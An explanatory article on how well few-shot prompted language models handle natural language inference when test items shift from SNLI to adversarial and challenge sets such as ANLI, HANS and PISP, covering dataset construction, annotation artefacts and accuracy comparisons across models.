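# Out-of-Distribution Robustness of In-Context Learning on Natural Language Inference

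## Natural language inference, few-shot prompting and distribution shift

Natural language inference (NLI), also called recognising textual entailment, is the task of classifying the relation between a premise, which is assumed to be true, and a hypothesis. The label is entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral otherwise. Researchers adopted NLI as a test of language understanding because much of a sentence's meaning lies in what follows from it.

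A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. After training on a large amount of ordinary text (pretraining), it can often do NLI when its prompt includes a few solved examples, called demonstrations. This is in-context learning (ICL), and it doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Models prompted this way do well on ordinary NLI test sets but worse on sets that researchers built to expose weaknesses. It is less clear why accuracy falls and how much of it a better prompt can recover.

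### The task and its two main datasets

The instructions that crowdworkers received for the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) contain a compact example. The premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", and three hypotheses go with it:

- "There are animals outdoors." (entailment)
- "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." (neutral)
- "The pets are sitting on a couch." (contradiction)

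The dogs may be puppies and there may be a stick, but the premise doesn't settle either point, so the middle pair is neutral. The contradiction depends on assuming that both sentences describe the same dogs at the same moment. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, give the example of one sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same boat, but are neutral if there may be two. Always assuming a shared event, however, would make "I had a sandwich for lunch today" contradict a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment.

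They addressed this by tying every pair to a single scene. The premises are captions from Flickr30k, a collection of photo descriptions. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk read the captions without seeing the photos. For each caption, they wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Workers could use their knowledge of the world, so the standard is common sense rather than strict logic. The dataset has 570,152 pairs, split almost evenly among the labels, with 10,000 pairs each for development and testing.

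For about a tenth of the pairs, four more people chose a label, and the majority of the five votes became the official ("gold") label. At least three of the five agreed in 98% of cases, and all five in 58%. An individual annotator's label matched the gold label 89% of the time, which is slightly inflated because the annotator's own vote counts towards the gold label. Annotators disagreed most about the neutral label. A model that scores around 90% on SNLI therefore agrees with the majority about as often as a single human annotator did. Some of its remaining errors will be on pairs that people also disagree about.

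Captions describe visible scenes in short sentences and rarely involve time, belief or obligation. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, therefore repeated the procedure with premises from ten genres, including telephone conversations, government documents, travel guides and fiction. Their corpus, MultiNLI, has 433,000 pairs, and its premises average 22 words, compared with 14 in SNLI. Annotators agreed about as often as they had on SNLI.

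MultiNLI also came with an early test of distribution shift. Its training data covers only five of its ten genres. The "matched" test set covers those five and the "mismatched" set covers the other five. The strongest model that Williams and colleagues trained, a neural network called ESIM, scored 72.3% on matched genres and 72.1% on mismatched ones, so its accuracy barely changed on new genres. The same MultiNLI-trained network scored only 60.7% on SNLI, where a copy trained on SNLI reached 86.7%. Accuracy fell far more on another dataset than on new genres within MultiNLI, but SNLI's captions are also an unusual genre, so the comparison can't separate the effect of changing dataset from the effect of changing genre.

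### A few-shot prompt and two ways to score it

The networks of 2015 and 2017 learned NLI from hundreds of thousands of labelled pairs. A few-shot prompt replaces all of that with a page of text. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, used the layout below, shown here with invented sentences and two demonstrations (a "2-shot" prompt):

```
Premise: A woman is cycling to work in the rain.
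Hypothesis: A woman is outdoors.
A. Entailment
B. Neutral
C. Contradiction
Answer: A

Premise: Three men are playing cards.
Hypothesis: The men are brothers.
A. Entailment
B. Neutral
C. Contradiction
Answer: B

Premise: The museum opened in 1911 and moved to a larger building in 1950.
Hypothesis: The museum has had more than one home.
A. Entailment
B. Neutral
C. Contradiction
Answer:
```

The prompt ends where the answer belongs, and the model has to continue the text. A zero-shot prompt would leave out the two solved pairs and keep only the test item, usually with an instruction.

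An experimenter can get a label from a language model by comparing likelihoods. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the experimenter takes whichever of "A", "B" and "C" has the highest. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the prediction is A, entailment. The experimenter ignores the remaining 0.1, which is spread over all other continuations. Madaan and colleagues use the negative logarithm of the probability and choose the smallest value; here the values are about 0.69, 1.20 and 2.30. When the options are words instead of letters, a label of several tokens can seem unlikely just because its probability is the product of several probabilities. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) therefore compared likelihood per token on most tasks in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3.

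The alternative is to let the model generate text and then read the label from it. This works with commercial models that don't expose their probabilities, and it lets the model write an explanation before giving a label. However, the output may contain no readable label. Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, found that the smaller open models in their tests often produced answers that were difficult to parse, so they added an instruction to end every response with "Label:" and the final answer. Likelihood scoring avoids this problem because it always selects one of the three labels. Two published accuracies can therefore differ partly because of the scoring method.

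### What "out of distribution" means without training

In ordinary machine learning, test items are out of distribution if they come from a different source than the training examples. The concern is that training fits the model's weights to quirks of the training source. In-context learning doesn't fit any weights to the task, so Brown and colleagues expected prompting to carry less risk than fine-tuning (further training on a labelled dataset) of learning an overly narrow distribution.

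Something still has to stand in for the training set. The prediction from a few-shot prompt can be written as

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y}\; p_\theta(y \mid x, D)$$

where $y$ ranges over the three labels, $x$ is the test item, $D$ is the set of demonstrations and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Each of the last three brings its own distribution:

- The weights $\theta$ reflect the pretraining data, along with any later tuning by the developer.
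- The demonstrations $D$ come from a labelled dataset, such as SNLI's training set.
- The test item $x$ comes from a test set, which may or may not belong to that same dataset.

In studies of ICL robustness, "distribution shift" mostly means a shift between the demonstrations and the test items. If the prompt contains eight SNLI pairs, for example, SNLI's test set is in-distribution and a test set from another source is out-of-distribution. Eight pairs are a very small sample, so "the distribution of the demonstrations" refers to the dataset the experimenter drew them from.

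Honda and Oka use a narrower definition: their out-of-distribution data have shifted *adversarially* from the demonstrations, which excludes a harmless change of topic. In one respect their definition is also looser. Their tests include Adversarial NLI (ANLI), whose annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models of the time. For those tests, Honda and Oka took the demonstrations from ANLI's own first-round training data, because ANLI's premises are much longer than those of other NLI datasets and they didn't want length to affect the comparison. They still count the ANLI test sets as out-of-distribution because the collection rounds and annotators differ. That is defensible, but it means their SNLI and ANLI scores come from different demonstrations as well as different test items.

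The pretraining data are the hardest of the three to determine. SNLI has been on the web since 2015, so a model's pretraining data may include its test pairs and their labels. If pretraining covered SNLI more thoroughly than a newer challenge set, accuracy would be lower on the challenge set regardless of the demonstrations. Even developers can have trouble keeping test data out of pretraining. Brown and colleagues tried to remove benchmark data from GPT-3's pretraining text, but a bug left some overlaps in place and retraining would have cost too much.

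Madaan and colleagues had pretrained two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, so they could check directly whether overlap with the pretraining text affected accuracy. They flagged test items that shared runs of eight tokens with that text and compared accuracy on the full test set with accuracy on the unflagged items. The overlap made almost no difference for SNLI and MultiNLI. Many flagged items probably shared only a premise with the pretraining text, since the premises come from public sources, and a premise without its hypothesis and label reveals little about the answer. The check is weaker for ANLI, because almost every item shared at least one such run and the strictest version of the test left very little clean data to compare. These results don't carry over to models whose pretraining data are secret, and outsiders can't repeat the check on those models.

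### The accuracy gap

The usual summary of a model's robustness is the accuracy gap:

$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{in-distribution}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{out-of-distribution}}$$

In an invented example, a model given eight SNLI demonstrations correctly labels 450 of 500 SNLI test items (90%) and 325 of 500 items from a challenge set (65%). The accuracy gap is 25 percentage points.

A smaller gap is an improvement only if out-of-distribution accuracy rises. Suppose someone now changes the prompt, and the model's correct answers fall from 450 to 410 on SNLI but stay at 325 on the challenge set. The gap shrinks to 17 points only because the model does worse on SNLI.

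This happens in practice. Honda and Oka tested Gemini-1.5-Pro, a Google model from 2024, with ordinary demonstrations and then with X²-ICL, a method in which the demonstrations give a possible reason for every label before choosing one. SNLI accuracy fell from 89.8% to 82.7%. On PISP, a challenge set of pairs that break the usual link between a hypothesis's wording and its label, accuracy went from 80.7% to 80.3%. The gap between the two sets dropped from about 9 points to about 2, and all of the improvement came from getting worse at SNLI. (The same change of prompt did raise this model's accuracy on ANLI, so the method isn't useless; the gap is just a bad way to judge it.)

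A raw accuracy gap can mislead when the two test sets have different numbers of labels. HANS, a challenge set used in many of these studies, has two labels and SNLI has three, so random guessing scores 50% on HANS and 33% on SNLI. Gaps are also noisier than the accuracies used to compute them. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ items is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 500 items per set, the invented accuracies of 90% and 65% have standard errors of about 1.3 and 2.1 points, which combine to about 2.5 points for the gap, before counting variation from the choice of demonstrations in the prompt. A single run of this size can't establish that a method narrowed the gap by two points.

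### GPT-3 and ANLI in 2020

The earliest few-shot prompting results on adversarial NLI are from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Each ANLI prompt gave a passage, then the hypothesis as a question, then the words "True, False, or Neither?", and the experimenters scored the three answers by likelihood. ANLI has three rounds of increasing difficulty, R1 to R3. The labels in its test sets are balanced, so guessing gives 33.3% accuracy. The table compares GPT-3's accuracy with the best fine-tuned result for each round in *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the dataset.

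| ANLI round | GPT-3, zero-shot | GPT-3, 50 demonstrations | Best fine-tuned model, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 34.6% | 36.8% | 73.8% |
| R2 | 35.4% | 34.0% | 50.7% |
| R3 | 34.5% | 40.2% | 48.3% |

R1 and R2 have 1,000 test items each, so the standard error is about 1.5 points. The R2 scores are indistinguishable from guessing, with or without demonstrations, and the few-shot R1 score is barely above chance. Fifty demonstrations clearly helped only on R3, where they took GPT-3 almost half of the way from chance to the best fine-tuned model. Oddly, fine-tuned models score lowest on R3. The seven smaller models in the GPT-3 family, with up to 13 billion parameters, stayed at about 33% throughout.

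Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 was generally weak at comparing two pieces of text. It also scored 49.4%, about chance level, on a task that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. But it could do some NLI from a prompt. On RTE, an older NLI dataset with two labels, it scored 69.0% with 32 demonstrations, close to the 71.7% of a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a standard model of the time.

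These scores were soon outdated. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) reported 47.0% on R3 without demonstrations, using a 137-billion-parameter model further trained on tasks phrased as instructions. Developers largely stopped reporting NLI results. According to Madaan and colleagues, GPT-3 was still the only major language model in 2024 whose release paper included any, which left later measurements to outside researchers.

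The GPT-3 results also can't be used to calculate the accuracy gap, because Brown and colleagues published no SNLI or MultiNLI score from which to subtract the ANLI score. They drew their demonstrations from the training set of the task they were testing, in this case ANLI, so demonstrations built on SNLI's photo captions can't explain why GPT-3 scored near chance.

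## How the adversarial and challenge test sets were made

NLI is the task of deciding how two texts relate, so a classifier given only one of them should do little better than always guessing the most common label, which is correct 34.3% of the time on SNLI. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, tested this with fastText, a simple classifier that uses only words and pairs of adjacent words. They trained it on the hypotheses and labels without the premises. It correctly labelled 67% of SNLI's test set and about 53% of MultiNLI's.

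### Annotation artefacts

The hypotheses leak their labels because the crowdworkers, who had to write a true, a possibly true and a false sentence for caption after caption, settled into habits. For the true sentence, they often made a word more general, so that a dog became an animal and a guitar an instrument. For the possibly true one, they added something the caption didn't mention, such as a motive or an adjective like "tall" or "sad". For the false one, they used "nobody" or "no", or said the people in the photo were sleeping, which contradicts nearly any activity. Gururangan and colleagues called these patterns annotation artefacts.

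Some single words in a hypothesis strongly predict its label. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, found that 99.7% of the SNLI training hypotheses containing "Nobody" are contradictions. So are 93.4% of those containing "cats", probably because many of SNLI's photos show dogs, and replacing the dog with a cat is an easy way to write a false hypothesis. Of the hypotheses containing "vacation", 91.0% are neutral, and of those containing "outdoors", 78.8% are entailments. MultiNLI's cues are weaker. "Never" indicates a contradiction 79.0% of the time, and no common word predicts entailment more than 55% of the time. Length also helps predict the label in SNLI, where half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments.

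The instructions probably encouraged some of this, because their example about two dogs in a field contains four features that became artefacts. The entailed sentence uses the words "animals" and "outdoors" and drops the number of dogs, and the neutral sentence adds a purpose, "to catch a stick".

Neural networks trained on the data benefited from these artefacts. The best of three networks that Gururangan and colleagues retrained on SNLI scored 93.4% on the items that fastText got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong. Since 72.7% is well above chance, the network had learned more than artefacts, but the easy items raised its overall score considerably, to 86.5%. In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) deleted every noun from MultiNLI's training and evaluation pairs. BERT still scored 73.4%, down from 83.7%, although people can hardly make sense of the resulting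 sentences.

Deleting the easy items doesn't solve the problem. For example, removing every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word only in entailed and neutral pairs, so it becomes a cue for those labels. Having a language model write the hypotheses doesn't solve it either. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a BERT classifier trained only on SNLI's hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on pairs that GPT-4 had written. GPT-4 had apparently reproduced the crowdworkers' habits more consistently than the crowdworkers themselves.

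Researchers therefore collected test items on which these shortcuts fail. For ANLI, annotators wrote new pairs and tried each one on a model, aiming to make it predict the wrong label. Other groups started from a known shortcut and either built pairs on which it fails or selected such pairs from existing test sets.

### ANLI's collection procedure

Nie and colleagues collected ANLI in three rounds, each with the same steps:

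1. An annotator on Mechanical Turk receives a short passage, which serves as the premise, and a target label.
2. The annotator writes a hypothesis that fits the target label but that the model is likely to get wrong.
3. The model labels the pair, and the annotator sees the probability it assigned to each label. If the model is right, the annotator tries again, up to 5 times in round 1 and 10 times in later rounds.
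4. If the model is wrong, the annotator explains why it might have failed, and two other people check the label. If they disagree, a third person breaks the tie. Annotators earn a bonus for each error that survives this check.
5. Nie and colleagues train a new model with the data from the finished round added, and the next round begins.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model to fool | BERT-Large | RoBERTa (several copies) | RoBERTa (several copies) |
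| Its NLI training data | SNLI, MultiNLI | The same, plus FEVER and round 1 | The same, plus round 2 |
| Source of passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia and other genres |
| Training pairs | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test pairs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Verified model errors | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average attempts per passage | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

BERT and RoBERTa are encoders, which turn text into numbers for a classifier and don't generate text. RoBERTa is a stronger version of BERT, pretrained for longer on more text. FEVER is a fact-checking dataset, which Nie and colleagues used in an NLI format. In rounds 2 and 3, they trained several copies of RoBERTa from different random starting points and picked one at random for each turn, so that annotators couldn't exploit the quirks of a single copy.

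The Wikipedia passages in the first two rounds are 250 to 600 characters long, which is several sentences, whereas SNLI uses a single caption. Round 3 added news, fiction, transcripts of court proceedings and presidential debates, how-to articles from WikiHow, and the longer passages from an older NLI dataset. The error rate rose slightly in round 3, probably because of the wider range of genres, since it fell again on Wikipedia passages alone, to 6.9%.

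In a typical item from round 2, the passage defines a melee weapon as one for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons. The hypothesis is "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The correct label is contradiction, but the model predicted entailment. Nearly every word of the hypothesis appears in the passage, and a reader can label the item correctly only by noticing that the passage contrasts the two kinds of weapon.

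The development and test sets contain only verified pairs that fooled the model, while the training sets also include unverified pairs that failed to fool it. The published error rates imply that only about a tenth of the round 1 training pairs are verified errors. In-context learning experiments often take their ANLI demonstrations from these training sets, as He, Wu and colleagues (2023) did in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*. Most demonstrations drawn at random from round 1 are therefore pairs that failed to fool BERT, whereas every round 1 test pair is one that it got wrong.

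Annotators also have personal writing styles, which a model could learn in place of the inference. Nie and colleagues therefore reserved some annotators for the test set and kept everything they wrote out of the training data. These annotators supplied only part of the test set, so ANLI's training and test pairs share some writers. Nie and colleagues call the effect of this overlap negligible, but the three models they trained on ANLI together with the other datasets all scored 3 to 5 points lower on the reserved annotators' pairs than on the full test set. Models without any ANLI training showed no such drop, so the models trained on ANLI seem to have learned a little of the annotators' style.

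ANLI's hypotheses contain fewer artefacts (clues that give away the label) than SNLI's, but they still contain some. A hypothesis-only RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scored 72% on SNLI but only 29% to 33% on the three ANLI rounds, which is no better than guessing, so the artefacts it learned from SNLI didn't help on ANLI. When the training data included ANLI, the hypothesis-only model reached 50%, 46% and 43% on the three rounds, so ANLI has artefacts of its own. On round 3, the model that also saw the passages scored only 44%.

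### The inferences that ANLI requires

A hypothesis counts as a success if it fools the model, whatever the reason. To find out what the annotators had come up with, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) had one linguist tag all 3,200 development pairs for *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, which took several hundred hours. The linguist tagged each pair only with the kinds of inference a person would need to reach the label. A second expert tagged 200 of the pairs and agreed on 92% of the decisions about the main categories. A pair can have several tags, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

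| Category | What the pair requires | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Outside facts, or a sense of what is plausible | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |
| Numerical | Dates, ages, counts and rankings | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Basic | Negation, comparison, "and" and "or", cause and effect, idioms | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Tricky | Wordplay, rearranged syntax, or what a speaker implies | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
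| Reference | Working out who or what a name or pronoun refers to | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |

Numerical items fell by half between the first and last rounds. The Wikipedia passages often open with dates of birth and death, which made such items easy for annotators to write, but the later models had trained on the numerical items from earlier rounds. The mix of inferences in each round therefore depends partly on what that round's model was bad at.

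Some of the outside facts stop being true over time. In one round 2 pair, the hypothesis is that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old. Films of that name came out in 1978 and 2004, so the entailment label was correct in 2019 but is now wrong.

Williams and colleagues measured each category's difficulty by averaging the probability that a model assigned to the correct label across the category's pairs. They name Reference as the hardest category overall, followed by Tricky and Reasoning, but the ranking isn't firm. The strongest model, a RoBERTa from round 3, averaged 0.41 on Reference, 0.44 on Basic, 0.45 on both Tricky and Reasoning, and 0.52 on Numerical. Several other models did worst on Tricky, and a later passage in the same paper calls Reasoning the hardest category.

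The paper also finds Wikipedia much easier than the other genres, with an average of 0.55 for this RoBERTa against 0.22 to 0.26 elsewhere. That comparison is hard to interpret because the Wikipedia items include those from the first two rounds, and the model was trained on those rounds' training data. Every item in the new genres comes from round 3, where annotators were trying to fool this same group of models.

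### An adversary from 2019

The ANLI test sets contain only pairs that BERT or RoBERTa got wrong in 2019. BERT's score on the round 1 test set is 0.0% by construction. The RoBERTa models from rounds 2 and 3 scored 19.3% and 20.4% on their own rounds, far below chance. These scores are above zero only because each annotator had to fool one copy of the model at a time.

ANLI's pairs were selected to exploit the weaknesses of encoders from 2019, not those of GPT-3.5, Llama 2 or the other language models that researchers have since prompted with them. For these later models, ANLI is a fixed set of difficult questions, so a low score may mean that the inferences are hard, that some labels are doubtful or that the model shares a weakness with the 2019 encoders.

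Some of the difficulty seems to be specific to the models that annotators were originally trying to fool. After training on the same data, XLNet, another network from 2019, scored 48.3% on round 3 and RoBERTa scored 44.4%, even though RoBERTa did better on round 1, SNLI and MultiNLI. This may also partly explain why GPT-3, which no annotator was trying to fool, got its best score on round 3, while the fine-tuned models got their worst scores there.

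### Sets that block particular shortcuts

He and colleagues also tested prompted language models on six other NLI challenge sets. Five come from a collection that Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) assembled from earlier work for *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*. That paper also introduced the names abbreviated as PICD (partial input, classifier-detected), PISP (partial input, surface patterns) and ISCS (inter-sentence, compositionality-sensitive).

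| Set | Shortcut that fails on it | Origin of the pairs | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | Judging by shared words | Templates | 30,000 |
| NaN | Reading "not" as denying the whole sentence | Examples from a grammar | 258 |
| Stress tests | Reacting to overlap, negation words, length or misspelling | Altered MultiNLI development pairs | About 9,800 per test; 31,000 for spelling |
| PICD | Hypothesis-only cues that fastText learned | SNLI test set | About 3,200 |
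| PISP | Particular words and phrases in the hypothesis | MultiNLI mismatched development set | About 370 |
| ISCS | Word-level cues from both texts | Existing evaluation sets | About 650 |

**HANS.** If all the words of a hypothesis appear in the premise, entailment is usually a good guess. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 such pairs in MultiNLI's training set where the guess is right and 261 where it is wrong, so a model has little reason to learn anything subtler. HANS contains pairs like this one:

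- Premise: "The doctor was paid by the actor."
- Hypothesis: "The doctor paid the actor."

The correct label is non-entailment. HANS also tests two narrower versions of the rule, which treat any unbroken run of words from the premise, or any complete clause within it, as entailed. Each version has ten templates, five where the rule works and five where it fails, and each template produced 1,000 pairs. McCoy and colleagues merged neutral and contradiction because the difference was often unclear, as when the premise says the actor paid the doctor and the hypothesis says the doctor paid the actor. A model that always answers entailment scores 50% on HANS, so accuracy on the non-entailment half is more informative than the total. On that half, the four networks they trained on MultiNLI scored below 10% in most cases.

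**NaN** tests negation that covers only part of a sentence, which a model will get wrong if it links "not" with contradiction. For example, "They saw not one but three dolphins" entails that they saw three dolphins. In *Not another Negation Benchmark*, Truong, Cohn and colleagues (2022) took premises of this sort from Pullum and Huddleston's 2002 account of English negation and wrote about five hypotheses for each, changing as few words as possible. Of the pairs, 45% are contradictions and only 17% are neutral, so always answering contradiction beats random guessing by 12 points.

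**Stress tests.** Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, began with 100 errors that a strong 2017 network had made on MultiNLI. Misleading word overlap accounted for 29% of them and negation words for 13%. They then altered MultiNLI's development pairs in ways that leave the label unchanged, mostly by adding statements that are always true:

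- The overlap test adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis, which lowers the share of words it has in common with the premise.
- The negation test adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis.
- The length test adds "and true is true" to the premise five times.
- The spelling test introduces typing errors, for example by swapping two adjacent letters in a word of the hypothesis.

The resulting English is strange, but in a sample, people's labels still matched the official ones on 91% of the overlap items and 85% of the length items.

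**PICD and PISP.** PICD consists of the SNLI test pairs that the hypothesis-only fastText classifier got wrong. PISP uses an explicit list of words and phrases instead. Liu and colleagues estimated how strongly each pattern $b$ predicts a label $l$ from the training data:

$$p(l \mid b) = \frac{\text{count}(b, l)}{\text{count}(b)}$$

For MultiNLI, they kept the patterns with a value above 0.7 and counted a pair as hard if every pattern in its hypothesis pointed to a wrong label. In an SNLI example from the same paper, the hypothesis describes a man with "no" chest hair who wrangles "his way" through a toilet seat. In SNLI's training data, "no" suggests contradiction (82.7%) and "his way" suggests neutral (82.4%), but the correct label is entailment.

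**ISCS.** Some shortcuts need words from both texts but ignore how those words fit together. Networks trained on sentences with their words shuffled lost only 1 to 4 points on SNLI and MultiNLI, as Nie, Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models*, showed. They trained a simple classifier on the words of the premise, the words of the hypothesis and pairs of words across the two, without any word order, and then gave each item $x$ with correct label $c^*$ a "lexically misleading score":

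$$\text{LMS}(x) = \max_{c \neq c^*} p(c \mid x)$$

An item's score is the highest probability that the classifier gives to a wrong label, and ISCS keeps items that score 0.7 or more. For example, if the correct label is entailment, ISCS keeps the item when the classifier gives contradiction a probability of 0.8, but drops it when that probability is 0.45, because the classifier was only unsure. One selected item describes a person as "not standing" and as "sitting". The individual words suggest a contradiction, and only their combination shows that the two descriptions agree.

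PICD, PISP and ISCS contain only existing text. PICD is the harder third of SNLI's test set, so SNLI demonstrations come from the same source as the test items, and PICD is out-of-distribution only in that the usual cues fail. Selecting items that a classifier gets wrong also tends to pick up items with disputed or mistaken labels.

The sets aren't interchangeable. When Liu and colleagues trained BERT to ignore word overlap, its accuracy rose by 7 points on HANS and fell by 4 on PISP. Accuracy estimates from the smallest sets are also imprecise. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is 2.9 points on NaN and 2.4 on PISP.

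## How much accuracy falls from SNLI to ANLI and other challenge sets

With eight demonstrations in the prompt, an August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly labelled 91% of SNLI test pairs, 88% of HANS pairs and 61% of pairs from ANLI's second round. Its accuracy was therefore 3 points lower on HANS than on SNLI, and 30 points lower on the ANLI pairs.

### Eight demonstrations, five models

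These scores come from Honda and Oka, who also tested two Google models and two smaller open ones. Phi-4 is a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. DeepSeek-R1-8B is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to reason in writing before it answers. The table gives accuracy in percent with plain demonstrations, which show only the pair and its label. The demonstrations come from SNLI, except in the ANLI columns, where they come from ANLI's first-round training data.

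| Model | SNLI | HANS | NaN | PISP | Stress tests | ANLI R1 | ANLI R2 | ANLI R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 90.95 | 88.05 | 75.97 | 77.90 | 78.25 | 70.67 | 61.05 | 61.58 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro (2024) | 89.80 | 86.85 | 75.39 | 80.66 | 84.30 | 74.04 | 64.48 | 64.08 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash (2025) | 87.15 | 73.05 | 74.32 | 72.91 | 80.45 | 69.23 | 61.74 | 59.54 |
| Phi-4 (2024) | 85.45 | 80.95 | 74.22 | 71.63 | 74.30 | 70.29 | 60.29 | 61.25 |
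| DeepSeek-R1-8B (2025) | 59.55 | 74.65 | 64.73 | 62.74 | 66.00 | 55.87 | 49.09 | 49.87 |

For the first four models, accuracy is 15 to 20 points lower on ANLI's first round than on SNLI, and 24 to 30 points lower on the second and third. On NaN and PISP, it is 9 to 15 points lower. Even so, all five models score far higher on ANLI than GPT-3, which scored at most 40.2% on any round in 2020.

HANS looks nearly harmless for GPT-4o partly because guessing scores 50% on a two-label set. A simple correction measures how far a model gets from chance to a perfect score:

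$$\text{corrected accuracy} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

GPT-4o's corrected accuracy is 0.86 on SNLI, 0.76 on HANS and 0.42 on ANLI's second round. With the correction, accuracy falls 10 points from SNLI to HANS instead of 3, which is still much less than the 44-point fall from SNLI to ANLI.

Accuracy on SNLI is a poor predictor of accuracy on ANLI. Phi-4 scored 5.5 points below GPT-4o on SNLI but within a point of it on all three ANLI rounds. Gemini-1.5-Pro scored slightly below GPT-4o on SNLI but 2.5 to 3.4 points above it on ANLI.

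Differences of that size are close to the variation between runs. Each score is an average over four runs, which used different demonstrations and different samples of up to 500 test items. The standard deviation across runs was around 2 points for most of the ANLI scores, so these data don't show whether ANLI's second or third round is harder for GPT-4o. Changing only the demonstrations can produce a larger spread. PISP has fewer than 500 pairs, so each run probably covered the whole set, but Gemini-2.0-Flash's accuracy on it still had a standard deviation of 3.9 points.

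DeepSeek-R1-8B is the exception. Its accuracy was 15 points lower on SNLI than on HANS, and also lower than on NaN, PISP and the stress tests, although SNLI is the only one of these sets that matches its demonstrations. HANS's smaller number of labels can't fully explain this, since NaN, PISP and the stress tests have three labels, like SNLI. Even after the correction for chance, the model does better on HANS (0.49) than on SNLI (0.39). One possible reason is that the model doesn't follow SNLI's convention that the premise and hypothesis describe the same scene, without which many of the contradictions would be neutral. Nobody seems to have tested this on DeepSeek-R1-8B.

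DeepSeek-R1-8B has the lowest ANLI scores of the five models, but its accuracy falls the least from SNLI to ANLI (4 to 10 points) because it also does so badly on SNLI.

### Model size and number of demonstrations

Honda and Oka always used eight demonstrations. Madaan and colleagues varied the number and tested six base models, which are pretrained but not tuned to follow instructions. Three were Meta's Llama 3.1 models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and the other three were from Mistral. The test sets included HANS and the development sets of SNLI, MultiNLI and ANLI's third round.

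Without demonstrations, all six models did poorly on these four sets. A single demonstration improved accuracy considerably. The gains were small after three or four demonstrations, and accuracy levelled off at around ten. One demonstration can show only one of the three labels, so it can hardly teach a model what separates them. It more likely shows the model what kind of answer to give. (Madaan and colleagues picked the demonstrations at random once for each number and then kept them fixed, so the exact shape of the curve depends on which pairs they happened to draw.)

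Larger models did better than smaller ones in both families. Meta trained the three Llama models on the same amount of text, so the improvement there comes from size, not extra data. The best models reached 80 to 90% accuracy on the easier sets. On ANLI's third round, the larger models far outperformed a fine-tuned BERT, but none exceeded 70%, even with 405 billion parameters and as many demonstrations as improved accuracy.

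Madaan and colleagues pretrained two models on 2 trillion tokens of text and tested both with four demonstrations at intervals during training. The 70-billion-parameter model began to improve on ANLI after about 250 billion tokens and overtook the fine-tuned BERT after about 500 billion. The 8-billion-parameter model never rose above chance on SNLI, MultiNLI or HANS. The released Llama 3.1 model of the same size, pretrained on over 15 trillion tokens, does much better, so small models seem to need a lot of text before they can do NLI from a prompt at all.

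The largest models may have little left to gain on the ordinary test sets. Madaan and colleagues read 40 of the MultiNLI pairs that Llama 3.1 405B got wrong and judged all of them open to interpretation to some degree. For one pair, 31 of 100 human annotators had chosen the same label as the model. If accuracy on those sets can barely rise, better models will narrow the gap mostly by scoring higher on the challenge sets.

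### Comparison with fine-tuned models

Accuracy falls further for fine-tuned models. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned 19 models with between 60 million and 13 billion parameters on ordinary NLI datasets and tested them on challenge sets. The first row of the table below gives the best result on each challenge set among models with at least 85% in-distribution accuracy. The second row gives the same study's scores for Mistral-7B, prompted with eight demonstrations and not fine-tuned. The table also repeats GPT-4o's scores from Honda and Oka for comparison.

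| Model | In-distribution | ANLI R1 | ANLI R2 | ANLI R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned model | 92.1% | 66.0% | 53.5% | 49.6% |
| Mistral-7B, 8 demonstrations | 59.7% | 48.0% | 44.9% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4o, 8 demonstrations | 91.0% | 70.7% | 61.1% | 61.6% |

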